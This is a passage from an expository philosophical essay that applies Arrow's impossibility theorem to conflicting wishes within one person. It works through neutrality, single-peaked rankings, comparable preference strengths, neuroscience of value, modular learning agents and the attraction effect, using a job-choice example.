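Neutrality is also harder to accept than Arrow's independence condition. For example, a doctor having dinner with a patient can praise her bland soup or admit that it is bland. He can also hide a grave diagnosis from her or disclose it. Honesty favours admitting and disclosing, whereas kindness, understood as the wish to spare her feelings, favours praising and hiding. Because the two values divide the same way in both cases, neutrality requires a doctor who prefers to praise the soup to prefer hiding the diagnosis too. But a decent person could easily praise the soup and disclose the diagnosis, because lying about the soup does little harm, while lying about the illness may stop the patient from getting treatment.

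Samuelson attacked neutrality with a similar example in 1977. Two hungry people are to share 100 chocolates, and each wants as many as possible. Many would say that if one person has all 100, it would be better to give one chocolate to the other. But then the second person's preference has prevailed over the first's, and neutrality implies that it would be best to give the second person all 100.

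Feldman and Serrano answer that one could call the first transfer neither better nor worse, and neutrality then makes all the divisions equally good. They add that majority voting is neutral, as is any procedure that counts preferences without weighing their strength. These replies do not help the doctor much. On the first reply, he would have to be indifferent about disclosing a grave illness because he was indifferent about the soup. On the second, he would have to settle both matters by counting how many of his values favor each option.

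Arrow's independence condition doesn't require different pairs of options to be treated alike. It compares the same pair in different profiles, so the doctor can let kindness decide about soup and honesty decide about illness. In Arrow's proof, a part that decides one pair does end up deciding every pair, but only because the domain contains enough profiles. A theorem about one fixed profile has to assume neutrality from the start, and anyone who finds that assumption unreasonable can reject the theorem.

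Hurley's answer to the single-profile theorems relies on supervenience, the principle that two things cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some other way. This requires the doctor to judge two situations alike if all the facts are alike. The soup and the diagnosis differ in many facts, so he can judge them differently even though his values divide over them in the same way. Supervenience also helps explain why honesty is rigid. If its ranking of two acts depends on what the acts are like, it cannot change while the acts and their circumstances stay the same.

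Supervenience is a weak requirement, though. No two real situations are exactly alike, so a doctor who disclosed diagnoses only on Tuesdays would not violate it. Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, suggests an intermediate requirement. A society may require a simple majority for ordinary decisions and a larger one for extraordinary ones, but we expect it to treat all ordinary decisions alike. Similarly, the doctor can have one policy for dinner conversation and another for medicine, as long as he follows each consistently.

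The theorem can still apply within each kind of choice. Morreau proves that neutrality, the Pareto condition and the ban on dictators are incompatible if the domain is rich. A domain is rich if, for every pattern in which the criteria could rank three options, at least one admissible profile has some three options ranked in that pattern. A domain can be rich even if each criterion ranks any particular options in only one way, because the variety can come from having many options. The woman therefore cannot rely on the doctor's example if she regards all her job comparisons as the same kind of choice. She could still object that a difference of $50,000 in pay should count for more than a difference of $500, but that objection uses information that her wishes' rankings don't contain.

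### The dispute over scientific theories

Philosophers of science have argued about rigid criteria in more detail than philosophers of mind have. Thomas Kuhn held that scientists judge theories by accuracy, simplicity and several other criteria, and that there are many acceptable ways to combine them. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, used Arrow's theorem to argue that there may be no acceptable way. He saw little wrong with unrestricted domain, since a rule for choosing theories should give a result however the criteria rank them.

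Morreau replied that some of those rankings are impossible. If one statistical model has fewer adjustable parameters than another, no discovery could make it the more complex of the two. Different data could have changed which model is more accurate, but only within limits. A straight line is a special case of a parabola, so the best parabola always fits the data at least as well as the best line.

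To show how much this matters, Morreau built a small model of science with seven theories and two criteria, simplicity and fit to the data. An unrestricted domain would contain more than 2.2 billion profiles, but at most 511 of them can arise in his model. His 2015 article *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, which has the same main title as Okasha's, extends the argument to real science.

Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, conceded that simplicity is probably rigid and that unrestricted domain then fails. But he pointed out that Arrow's theorem also holds on many smaller domains. Nobody in the debate had shown whether one fixed ranking was enough to escape it. (Okasha's own preferred escape, through richer information than rankings, does not depend on the answer.)

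Nguyen showed that one fixed ranking is enough to avoid Arrow's result, and that a theorem published by Toyotaka Sakai and Masaki Shimoji in 2006 already implied this. His construction resembles how job seekers often choose. Suppose pay always ranks the woman's jobs ABC, while her other wishes can rank them in any way. Only A and B pay at least $75,000. She prefers any job that pays that much to any job that pays less, and lets curiosity choose between A and B. Her overall preference is always an ordering. Neither pay nor curiosity is a dictator, because curiosity can overrule pay by putting B above A but can never put C above A. The rule also meets the Pareto and independence conditions.

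Free time has no influence under this rule, but it can have some if there are more jobs. If there are five jobs with different salaries, the woman can put the best-paid job first, then order the next two by curiosity and the last two by free time. Each wish then decides at least one comparison.

Nguyen also proved a limit on such rules when rankings have no ties. A part settles a pair if the overall preference on that pair follows the part's preference in every profile. For any three options, either the part with the fixed ranking settles at least one pair, or some other part settles all three pairs. So if the woman does not want pay to settle any comparison among A, B and C, she has to let one other wish settle them all, and cannot have two changeable wishes share the decisions.

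Nguyen thinks rules like this are hard to justify among people, because there is no obvious reason to favour the person whose preferences are fixed. He finds them more reasonable in science, where a rule could put the most complicated theories at the bottom and rank the rest by accuracy. A mind is more like science than a society here, because curiosity has no right to equal treatment and the woman wrongs nobody by giving pay a special role. But she may regret the rule if job C turns out to be the most interesting and leave the most free time, because no change in those wishes can lift it above A or B.

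Which result applies to a mind therefore depends on its parts. If the parts are drives whose rankings can vary widely and independently, they provide most of the variety Arrow's theorem needs. If they are a mixture of drives and one rigid criterion, rules like the salary threshold are possible. If every part is rigid, as Hurley thought values are, an impossibility can arise only if we accept neutrality.

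### Single-peaked rankings

Arrow's theorem can also fail to apply when every part can change its ranking, if the rankings always have enough in common. The best-known case is single-peaked rankings. Rankings are single-peaked if the options can be arranged along one line so that each part has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it in either direction. With three options, this means no part ranks the middle one last.

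The woman's original wishes do not fit this description, because each job comes last for one of them. But suppose she learns that job B leaves more free time than job A, though still less than job C.

| Part | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish for money | A | B | C |
| Curiosity | B | C | A |
| Wish for free time | C | B | A |

Now no wish ranks B last, so the rankings are single-peaked along the line A, B, C. Under majority rule, B beats both A and C, and C beats A, each by two to one. The cycle has disappeared, and she ranks the jobs B, C, A.

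The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority rule always gives an ordering when there is an odd number of voters and their rankings are single-peaked along the same line. The winner is the median voter's favourite, which is the middle one when all the voters' favourites are placed in order along the line. Here the median part is curiosity. No part has to be a dictator, because a different part may be the median in another profile. Single-peakedness is a restriction of the same general kind as Binder's Value Overlap, and it has to hold in every profile that could arise. If job B might just as easily have left the woman less free time than job A, her original cycle is still possible.

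With an even number of parts, majority rule can fail to produce a transitive ranking even when each part's ranking is single-peaked. This happens if the woman's only parts are her curiosity, which ranks the jobs BCA, and her original wish for free time, which ranks them CAB. Both rankings are single-peaked along the line B, C, A. The two parts split evenly between A and B, and between B and C, so majority rule makes her indifferent between the jobs in each pair. If her indifference were transitive, she would also be indifferent between A and C, but both parts prefer C to A.

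One remedy is to add a phantom voter, a device Hervé Moulin introduced in 1980. A phantom voter is a fixed ranking, single-peaked along the same line, that counts as one more vote. If the phantom ranks the jobs CBA, majority rule also gives CBA. In a person, a fixed habit or default could serve as this extra vote without being one of her wishes.

Single-peaked rankings arise naturally when everyone cares about the same feature of the options but wants different amounts of it. Voters, for example, may all judge candidates by how far left or right they are. If the woman's jobs differed only in their hours, and longer hours brought more pay, her wish for money would rank the longest hours first, her wish for free time would rank the shortest first, and a third wish might favour something in between. But her curiosity depends on the subject of the work, so its ranking need not follow the hours.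 We usually distinguish wishes by the different features they respond to, so there is less reason to expect the wishes in one mind to rank options along a single shared line than to expect this of voters.

Having a separate line for each feature does not help enough. *Intradimensional single-peakedness and the multidimensional Arrow problem* considers people who rank options on several dimensions at once. Even if their rankings are single-peaked within each dimension, any procedure that meets conditions like Arrow's makes one dimension dominant.

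Deliberation may sometimes create a shared line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence from List and colleagues (2013) that discussion can bring a group's preferences closer to being single-peaked. The woman might likewise come to compare her three offers by how much of her life each would give to work. But that evidence concerns people who talk to one another, and one person's wishes may not converge in the same way when she thinks a decision over.

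## Whether the strengths of the parts' preferences can be compared

Arrow left strengths of preference out of his framework because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he saw no way to say how strong one person's preference must be to make up for another's opposite preference. Such comparisons are less obviously impossible within one person, since people often say they care more about free time than about money.

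### Why measurement is not enough

In 1970 Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework so that each voter gives every option a number, called a utility, instead of only ranking the options. Suppose that the woman's wishes score the three jobs like this:

| Part | Job A | Job B | Job C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish for money | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Curiosity | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Wish for free time | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Sum | 18 | 16 | 13 |

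These are the same rankings that produced her original cycle, but if she adds the scores, A comes first, B second and C third. Adding scores can never produce a cycle, because the totals are numbers and can always be put in order.

Economists often use gambles to define such scores. Money's score of 6 for job B means that if the woman cared only about money, she would be indifferent between job B and a gamble with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C. Preferences between such gambles fix the relative sizes of the gaps between a wish's scores, but not the zero point or the unit, just as the same temperatures can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Curiosity's scores could therefore be 0, 20 and 6 instead of 0, 10 and 3, since both sets describe the same attitudes to gambles.

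Doubling curiosity's scores makes the totals 18, 26 and 16, so B wins. This changes only the unit, not the strength of the woman's curiosity. Unless something determines how many units of money match one unit of curiosity, she can't use the scores to decide which job to take.

Sen generalized this into a requirement that a rule derive the same overall ranking from any two sets of scores that carry the same information. When strengths are measurable but not comparable between parts, changing the unit or zero point of any one part's scale doesn't change the information. Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility still holds in this case.

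To see why, consider jobs A and B alone. Under Arrow's independence condition, the woman's ranking of this pair can depend only on the scores that her wishes give to these two jobs. Her wish for money gives A a 10 and B a 6. Subtracting 6 from all of that wish's scores and dividing by 4 turns these into 1 and 0. Any two unequal scores can be rescaled in the same way, to 1 for the preferred job and 0 for the other. The scores for a single pair therefore contain no more information than a ranking. The size of a gap is meaningful only in relation to a third job, which the woman cannot use under independence.

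She could set the units by giving each wish's favourite job 10 points and its least favourite none, as the table does. This rule breaks independence. Suppose she learns that job C leaves far more free time than she thought, so its lead over B on free time doubles. On a scale from 0 to 10, free time now gives A only 4 points instead of 8. B now beats A by 16 to 14, although she has learned nothing about either of them.

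But if the units are comparable, adding the scores meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for scores. The zero points need not be comparable, because adding 5 to each of curiosity's scores adds 5 to every job's total, so their order stays the same. Some other rules do require comparable levels. The philosopher John Rawls's difference principle ranks societies by how well their worst-off members fare, and the woman could similarly rank the jobs by their lowest scores. Each job scores zero for one wish, so all three would tie. If she breaks the tie by the second-lowest scores, which are 8, 6 and 3, A wins again.

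A rough comparison may be enough. If one point of curiosity counts for *w* points of money or free time, A scores 18, B scores 6 + 10*w* and C scores 10 + 3*w*. Job A wins whenever *w* is below 1.2. So if the woman is sure that a point of curiosity is worth no more than a point of money, she can choose A without knowing the exact rate. The choice remains open only if her estimates of *w* fall on both sides of 1.2.

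### Shared grades

Grades contain more information than rankings but less than scores of this kind. Someone who calls one job good and another terrible has said more than someone who merely ranks the first above the second, but she has not said that the step from poor to acceptable is as large as the step from good to excellent. Suppose that the woman grades each job on each of her wishes:

| Part | Job A | Job B | Job C |
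|---|---|---|---|
| Wish for money | excellent | acceptable | terrible |
| Curiosity | terrible | excellent | poor |
| Wish for free time | good | terrible | excellent |
| Median grade | good | acceptable | poor |

A job's median grade is the middle one of its three. Ranking the jobs by their medians gives ABC. This rule meets Arrow's conditions once they refer to grades instead of rankings. In particular, the comparison of A and B depends only on their grades, and no wish is a dictator. The rule can also overrule a majority. Curiosity and free time both prefer C to A, but A has the better median. In a 2012 interview, Arrow accepted that grading opens possibilities that his framework had left out.

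The method requires each grade to mean the same thing for every wish. Suppose the grades for free time are harsher, with C acceptable, A poor and B terrible. The ranking for free time is still CAB, but the medians of A and C both fall to poor, and B wins with a median of acceptable. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who developed a voting method from median grading, therefore insist that voters share a common language of grades. Morreau showed in 2016 that if voters may have very different standards for awarding a grade, their grades contain no more information than their rankings, and an impossibility result close to Arrow's holds.

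The parts of one person may not share a common language, even though she learned the word "excellent" only once. She may call pay excellent if it is more than most of her friends earn, and a subject excellent if she would happily study it for the rest of her life. It is then unclear whether the two grades express the same degree of approval. Drives such as hunger don't involve words, so a common standard for them would have to come from the way the brain works.

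### Whether one person has a common scale

In *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, Kavka (1991) questions the common belief that combining preferences is much easier for an individual than for a society. One reason for the belief is that if a person's choices satisfy certain consistency axioms, an observer can describe her as maximising expected utility on a single scale, fixed except for its unit and zero point. A society seems to have nothing similar. Kavka replies that a person with conflicting desires also has to combine them, and may find them as hard to compare as a society finds its members' preferences.

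The single scale is little help to the woman because it describes her choices after she has settled the conflict. If she finds A and B equally good overall and adds her wishes' scores, a point of curiosity must count for 1.2 points of money. An observer can work out this rate from her preferences, but she cannot use it to form them. The axioms also assume that her preferences contain no cycles, and a conflict among her wishes might cause one.

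Still, one person has a common measure for the strengths of her parts' preferences that two people lack. The woman can ask how long a commute she would accept for a more interesting job, and how long a commute for a better-paid one. This test proves little between two people, because one may mind commuting more than the other, but here the same woman would make both commutes.

Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, doubt that people have stable rates of exchange like this. They cite evidence that the amount people pay to relieve pain depends heavily on how much money they have available. If everyone had a common scale of value, they argue, converting pain into money should be easy.

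According to Walasek and Brown, we compare options only by specific values, such as a candidate's worth as a researcher or as a teacher. Suppose a university is choosing between two lecturers. The first has an h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work) of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10. The second has 40 and 7. If research and teaching share no higher scale, there is no fact about whether the first lecturer's lead of 22 in research outweighs the second's lead of 3 in teaching. The university can decide by one value alone or count how many values favour each candidate. Walasek and Brown conclude that Arrow's theorem applies to individuals, and they illustrate this with three flats whose rankings by location, rent and size form Condorcet's pattern.

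The claim that cycles are then inevitable is too strong. Someone who makes location a dictator in Arrow's sense, and considers rent only to break ties, will never have a cycle.

The psychologist Jonathan Baron argues against such views by pointing to easy choices. A pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection would not hesitate to accept a treatment that raised her risk of miscarriage by one in 100,000. Baron takes this to show that she can trade one value off against the other. Walasek and Brown reply that she could make the same choice without any trade-off, for instance by following a simple rule. But if her rule were to treat the infection whatever the risk to her pregnancy, she would also accept a treatment certain to cause a miscarriage. Many people would change their answer somewhere between these extremes. This suggests that they can compare the two values at least roughly, though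 a rule that ignores all risks below some threshold would also explain it. The woman with the job offers may need only a rough comparison.

### Evidence for a common currency in the brain

Some neuroscientists think the brain supplies a common scale, which they call a common currency of value. Most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity.

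In *The root of all value*, Levy and Glimcher (2012) combined thirteen fMRI studies in which people received or chose money, food, social rewards and other things. For each study, they found the point where brain activity was most closely related to value. These points clustered in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain. They concluded that a small region there tracks the value of different rewards on one scale.

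Levy and Glimcher recognised that overlap was not enough to show a common scale, because a region could respond to both money and food and still use a different scale for each. On a common scale, two rewards that a person finds equally desirable should produce equal activity. They knew of two studies that met this test. One compared money with time spent looking at attractive faces, and the other used safe and risky choices involving money and food. They also noted that money was one of the rewards in every experiment they had reviewed, so there was little evidence about choices that did not involve money.

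Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Where our brain computes value* (2009) describes one in which people in a scanner made real purchases of food, other goods and gambles for money. Activity in a single area of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex correlated with how much they valued items of all three kinds. In *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2011), Levy and Glimcher had hungry and thirsty people make risky choices for money, food and water. Participants who avoided risk with one kind of reward tended to avoid it with the others too. This could be because people value all three rewards through one process, or because some people are generally more cautious than others.

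The literature has since grown well beyond thirteen studies, and *The Valuation System* is a meta-analysis of 206. *Economic value in the Brain* pooled 24 studies, with 731 participants, that used an auction in which bidders do best by bidding what an item is worth to them. Higher bids went with more activity in several regions, including the ventral striatum, a structure deep in the brain, and parts of the right prefrontal cortex, so a common currency, if there is one, may not be confined to one region.

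All these studies measure the value of a whole item to a whole person, which is the result of combining her wishes. Any rule that produces an ordering could give each job a single value, including a rule under which money is a dictator. To show that the brain compares the strengths of different wishes, researchers would have to find separate signals for, say, pay and free time, and show that a large difference in one can make up for a small difference in the other. Some findings come closer to this, such as the report in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* that individual cells in the orbitofrontal cortex integrate several dimensions of an offer.

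### The case against a common currency

Hayden and Niv (2021) argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that the brain may not normally compute values on a common scale. They accept that activity in several regions correlates with value. But researchers infer value from choices, so anything that influences choices will correlate with it too, including attention, arousal and preparation for movement. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* raises a similar problem about studies that use only rewards. A larger reward is both more valuable and more noticeable, so a region's response to it may reflect either.

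Some cells' responses are also hard to reconcile with a common scale. In a 1999 experiment that Hayden and Niv discuss, cells in the orbitofrontal cortex responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. A value on a fixed scale would have stayed the same. Later studies found some cells with more stable responses, but Hayden and Niv judge that most findings show responses that depend on the alternatives. One explanation is that a cell has a limited range of firing rates, which it adjusts to the rewards on offer. If so, the brain does something like the woman's rescaling from 0 to 10, and news about job C could reverse her preference between A and B.

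Hayden and Niv propose a more demanding test. In a 2016 experiment, monkeys saw pictures that promised 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 millilitres of juice, and researchers could use activity in the orbitofrontal cortex to tell, better than by chance, which amount was on offer. The activity might have represented the amounts on a scale of value, or it might merely have distinguished four outcomes. If it represented them on a scale of value, two offers of 0.05 millilitres together should produce about the same activity as one offer of 0.10. In 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had tested this.

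They also describe how an animal could choose well without representing values. In some forms of reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, the learner adjusts only its tendencies to act. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The learner may end up always choosing the third, with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It behaves as well as possible, but we can't tell from those tendencies that the second action is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third.

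People sometimes choose as this theory predicts. In a 2015 study by Palminteri and colleagues, participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. When they later had to choose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones, they tended to take the punishing one. This makes little sense if they had stored each option's value, but it fits if they had learned to prefer one option in each pair and avoid the other.

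Hayden and Niv claim that the brain usually chooses without calculating values, for example by comparing options on one feature at a time, but they do not deny that it can calculate them when it needs to. Choosing a job is a slow and important decision, so it may be one of the exceptions. Researchers also disagree about what the orbitofrontal cortex contributes. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* defends the causal link stated in its title, while Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that simple choices do not require this area when the chooser has already experienced the values involved.

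How much this dispute matters depends on why someone applies Arrow's theorem to minds. If the aim is to describe how the woman's preferences arise, any exchange rate in her brain, sensible or not, is enough to show that her aggregation rule uses more than rankings. But such a rate is not enough to establish how she should decide, because she could discover that her brain counts each point of curiosity double and still wonder whether it should.

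### Parts that could exaggerate

A comparable scale would also let a part gain influence by overstating the strength of its preference. If curiosity scored job B at 13 when its real strength was 10, B would beat A by 19 to 18. Borda's voting method has a similar weakness. When critics pointed this out, he reportedly replied that he meant the method for honest people.

Systems in the brain might compete in ways that have the same effect as dishonesty, though it would be odd to call a wish for free time dishonest. Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo (2014), in *Resource Allocation in the Brain*, model a brain that performs three tasks at once, each with its own system. The systems draw on a limited supply of resources, such as the oxygen and glucose that neurons need to fire. Each system does worse the further its supply falls short of its needs, and gains nothing from a surplus. A coordinator divides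 the resources to maximize the sum of the systems' performances, weighted by the importance of their tasks. It has full information about the needs of one system, which handles a basic motor task, but the other two systems have information about their needs that the coordinator lacks.

The coordinator can only hand out resources, so it cannot reward a system for honesty. Alonso and colleagues prove that its best policy is to give each of the two systems what it asks for, up to a cap. Each system is guaranteed a minimum, and its cap rises above that minimum only if the other system asks for less than its own guarantee. For example, suppose both systems are guaranteed 4 units. If the first asks for only 2, the coordinator might raise the second's cap to 5 and give the other spare unit to the motor task.

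Under this policy a system never gains by exaggerating, because its request does not affect its cap. If it needs less than the cap, an honest request brings everything it can use, and if it needs more, a larger request brings nothing extra. The brain would not need messages to achieve this, since each system could use resources until it had enough or the coordinator stopped supplying them.

The policy has a drawback. If the coordinator knew all the needs and lacked the resources to meet them, it would spread the shortage so that every system fell a little short. With caps, the brain performs easy tasks perfectly and difficult ones much worse. Alonso and colleagues find that this fits experiments in which people do two things at once.

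The coordinator's goal is a weighted sum, so the model assumes, rather than shows, that the strengths of different parts' preferences can be compared. The coordinator's problem is also easier than the woman's. Each system cares only about its own share, and the coordinator can divide resources in any proportion, whereas the woman cannot take two-fifths of one job and three-fifths of another. In 1973 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that when three or more outcomes are possible and preferences are unrestricted, any procedure without a dictator or an element of chance sometimes rewards misrepresenting one's preferences. His result covers procedures based on reported strengths as well as those based on reported rankings.

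### Adding the values of separate learners

Computer simulations show that adding the strengths of the parts' preferences can work well once the parts share a scale. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues simulated a creature that moves around a grid with four resources, each most plentiful in a different place. The creature has four internal levels, like an animal's water and blood sugar. Each level slowly falls unless the creature finds the matching resource, and the aim is to keep all four near a target of 5.

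The researchers compared a single neural network, trained on a reward that combined all four needs, with a set of four smaller networks, or modules, each trained on a reward for one need. For every possible move, each module estimated how much future reward the move would bring for its own need. The creature added the four estimates and usually made the move with the highest total.

The modular creature reached its targets sooner than the single network, which needed a long initial period of random moves to learn well. The modular design did at least as well with hardly any. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the modules explored for one another, because whenever one need prevailed, the creature went to places the other modules would not have chosen. Halfway through some runs, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, a value new to the creature. The modular creature kept its other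 three levels steady, while the single network did not clearly recover.

The group extended these results to various environments in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023). The modular creatures again explored without outside prompting and adapted better to change, and they still coped as the number of competing needs grew. They suggest that similar advantages may explain why people have so often described themselves as having several selves.

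The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the modules as independent subagents that compete when the creature selects an action. The modules learn independently, but their competition depends on a scale that the researchers gave them. In the 2022 version, every module had the same target, starting level, reward formula and discount rate for future rewards. A module's reward is the reduction in the square of its distance from the target. More urgent needs automatically count for more, because a gain of one unit gives 7 points to a module that is four units short (16 − 9), but only 1 point to a module that is one unit short (1 − 0). Doubling one module's rewards would also have doubled its estimates, with the same effect as doubling the scores of the woman's curiosity.

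Dulberg and colleagues, citing Hayden and Niv, argue for keeping the rewards separate partly because the brain may have no common currency. But adding the modules' estimates also requires a common currency, at a later stage. The design does remove the incentive to exaggerate, because each module learns by correcting its estimates against the rewards it receives and so would unlearn any overstatement.

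In animals, natural selection might already have matched the scales, because an animal that let hunger outweigh thirst too often would die. Walasek and Brown doubt that evolution had to produce a common currency for everything. It may have given people a taste for symmetrical faces and a taste for high-calorie drinks, each useful, without giving them a way to trade one off against the other. The case for a natural exchange rate is better for hunger and thirst than for the woman's wishes, since her ancestors' survival never depended on weighing a salary against interesting work.

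## Whether a mind must meet Arrow's other conditions

If nothing determines how much one wish counts against another, the woman can rely only on how each wish ranks her options. Arrow's theorem is then a problem for her if her preferences also meet, or ought to meet, his independence condition, the Pareto condition and the ban on dictators.

### Independence and Borda counting

In an election, the independence condition saves effort, because comparing two candidates requires only the voters' rankings of those two. It also removes one reason for voters to lie about their rankings. Suppose five voters rank three candidates, and each ballot gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third.

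| Ballots | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three voters rank ABC | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Two voters rank BCA | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B beats A 7 to 6, although three of the five voters prefer A to B. If A's supporters pretend that their ranking is ACB, the totals become 6 for A, 5 for C and 4 for B, so A wins. They gain by misstating their opinion of C. Under a rule that meets Arrow's condition, a false statement about C could not change the result between A and B.

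The same table could describe a woman with five wishes and three job offers. In *Election Paradoxes And Faustian Agents*, Vienneau (2015) asks whether models of multiple selves could use the many voting procedures that the mathematician Donald Saari has analysed, instead of only majority voting on pairs of options. The worry that voters will lie on their ballots mostly disappears, because wishes don't fill in ballots.

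The other rationale may be stronger for a person than for an electorate. An election has an official list of candidates, but the woman's list of jobs has no obvious end. It could include her present job, or jobs she might still apply for. If she removes C and counts again, A beats B 3 to 2. Job C was never close to winning, yet her choice between A and B depends on whether she counts it. Unless she has a reason to include some jobs and leave out others, the result is arbitrary.

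Borda's method has some merit here. The two wishes that favour B place C between B and A, whereas the three that favour A place nothing between A and B. This may be a sign that the two wishes are stronger. But the number of jobs in between is a poor measure of strength. If A pays $90,000, C pays $89,500 and B pays $89,000, a ranking by pay puts A two places above B, though the difference is only $1,000. A woman who can compare the strengths of her wishes directly doesn't need this indirect evidence. If she can't, she might reasonably decide that such evidence is better than none and give up independence.

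### Two conditions with one name

When the woman strikes C off her list, the menu changes but her wishes' rankings stay the same, so her reversal violates menu consistency, not Arrow's condition. Binder, Codognato and colleagues (2015), in *Individual and Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, summarise a paper on family bargaining that uses the name the two conditions share, "independence of irrelevant alternatives", for a menu condition. Under that condition, a family that would agree on an outcome must still agree on it if only other outcomes become impossible.

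A person can violate either condition without violating the other. Suppose the woman calculates the Borda points for all three jobs once and keeps the resulting order, BAC, whatever happens to the offers. If employer C withdraws, she still prefers B to A, so her choices are menu consistent. But if the two wishes that rank the jobs BCA had ranked them BAC, the totals would have been 8 for A, 7 for B and 0 for C. She would then have preferred A to B, even though every wish would have ranked those two jobs as before.

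A polite guest who never takes the largest slice of cake shows the reverse. Offered a small, a medium and a large slice, he takes the medium one, but without the large slice he takes the small one. His choice between small and medium changes with the menu. Yet on any given plate, he compares the slices that politeness allows him only by how his appetite ranks those slices, as Arrow's condition requires. According to Binder and colleagues, Nick Baigent and Wulf Gaertner laid the groundwork in 1996 for the formal study of choices constrained by norms.

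A violation of Arrow's condition is evidence of menu inconsistency if the woman considers only how her wishes rank the jobs on offer. Suppose all three jobs are on offer and her wishes rank A and B the same way in two profiles, but she prefers A in one profile and B in the other. Once C is removed, the two profiles are identical, so her preference between A and B must be the same in both. Removing C has therefore changed her preference in at least one of them.

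To infer a violation of Arrow's condition from menu inconsistency, we must make a different assumption, that if every wish ranks a job last, her preference between the other jobs is the same as if that job were not on offer. Suppose that removing C changes her preference from B to A while her wishes' rankings stay the same. By the assumption, she would also prefer A if C were still on offer but came last in every ranking. Her preference between A and B therefore depends on where her wishes rank C, which violates Arrow's condition. Borda's method satisfies the assumption, since A beats B by one point both when C is absent and when C is last in every ranking. The polite guest does not satisfy it, because a large slice on the plate makes the medium one permissible even if he dislikes large slices.

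### The attraction effect

In 1992 the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson and the psychologist Amos Tversky offered 106 people a choice between $6 and an elegant pen, and 36% chose the pen. They offered another 115 people the same two options and a clearly less attractive pen. Only 2% chose the inferior pen, but 46% chose the elegant one. This is an example of the attraction effect, in which an option becomes more popular when a clearly worse version of it is available.

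If everyone had chosen the best option from a fixed ranking, the inferior pen could only have drawn people away from the elegant one. Chance might explain this one result, because two groups of this size would differ by ten points or more about one time in eight even if the inferior pen made no difference. But there are many other reports of preferences that reverse when an irrelevant option appears. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, cite examples published between 1982 and 2021.

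Borda counting inside a person would produce the attraction effect. Suppose a man's wish for money ranks the cash first, the elegant pen second (because he could resell it) and the inferior pen last. His liking for good pens ranks the elegant pen first, the inferior pen second and the cash last. Without the inferior pen, the cash and the elegant pen tie at one point each. Adding the inferior pen gives the elegant pen three points and the cash two.

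Other explanations fit the same choices without violating Arrow's independence condition. The inferior pen may help people see how good the elegant one is, and so change how one of their parts ranks it against the cash. Or comparing two pens may draw their attention to quality and away from money. Leibo and colleagues treat such menu effects as failures of the independence condition, but the choices alone don't establish this. To test the condition, researchers would have to keep the menu fixed and change only how people's parts rank the third option. For example, they could tell some participants that the inferior pen writes better than it looks, and check that this doesn't change how each part ranks the other two options.

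### What is wrong with a dictator

A citizen whose preferences never count has a grievance, but a wish has no life of its own that a decision could affect. A rule that always favours a person's wish for money can harm only that person, and only if she would be better off with more of what her other wishes favour.

Some philosophers think a person ought to have firm priorities. Van Gils (2019) describes the ideal of shaping one's practical identities into a harmonious whole that settles what to do when they conflict. He finds this ideal in the work of Harry Frankfurt, who wrote that a person answers the question of how to live by what he cares about and how he ranks those things in importance. But an order of importance is much weaker than a dictatorship. The woman can think pay matters more than interesting work and still give up $100 a year for a far more interesting job, whereas she could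 not give up even a dollar if her wish for higher pay were a dictator.

How bad this is depends on how finely the dictator distinguishes between the options. Suppose the dictator is a concern to earn a decent salary, and it ranks all salaries between $50,000 and $100,000 as equal. All three jobs then tie, and her choice among them can depend on her other wishes. The concern is still a dictator, because it prevails whenever it has a strict preference, but she may hardly notice it.

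Leibo and colleagues use the example of someone who belongs both to a group that forbids alcohol and to a whisky club to argue that the strengths of the two influences cannot be compared. The group objects equally to every Scotch, while the club favours smoky ones. He can still rank his drinks consistently by putting the ban first and using the club's taste to break ties. He then prefers water to smoky Scotch, and smoky Scotch to any other Scotch. The ban is a dictator in Arrow's sense, but the club's taste still determines which Scotch he would choose if he had to drink one.

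### Faustian characters

The economists Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied Arrow's theorem to the individual in a 1986 essay named after Goethe's Faust, who complains that two souls live in his breast. They treat a person as a set of aspects, each with its own preferences. Vienneau (2010) explains in *Faustian Agents* that Krause calls an agent's method of choosing based on these different rankings its "character". Two people with the same aspects and rankings could therefore choose differently because their characters differ. Krause also lets the rankings change with experience.

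Arrow's theorem limits which characters are possible. One possible character is the fanatic, who lets a single aspect decide everything and so has a dictator in Arrow's sense. Leibo and colleagues take the fanatic from Steedman and Krause, along with the person who vacillates until time pressure forces an irreversible choice. Someone who uses Borda's method is neither, but she violates Arrow's independence condition.

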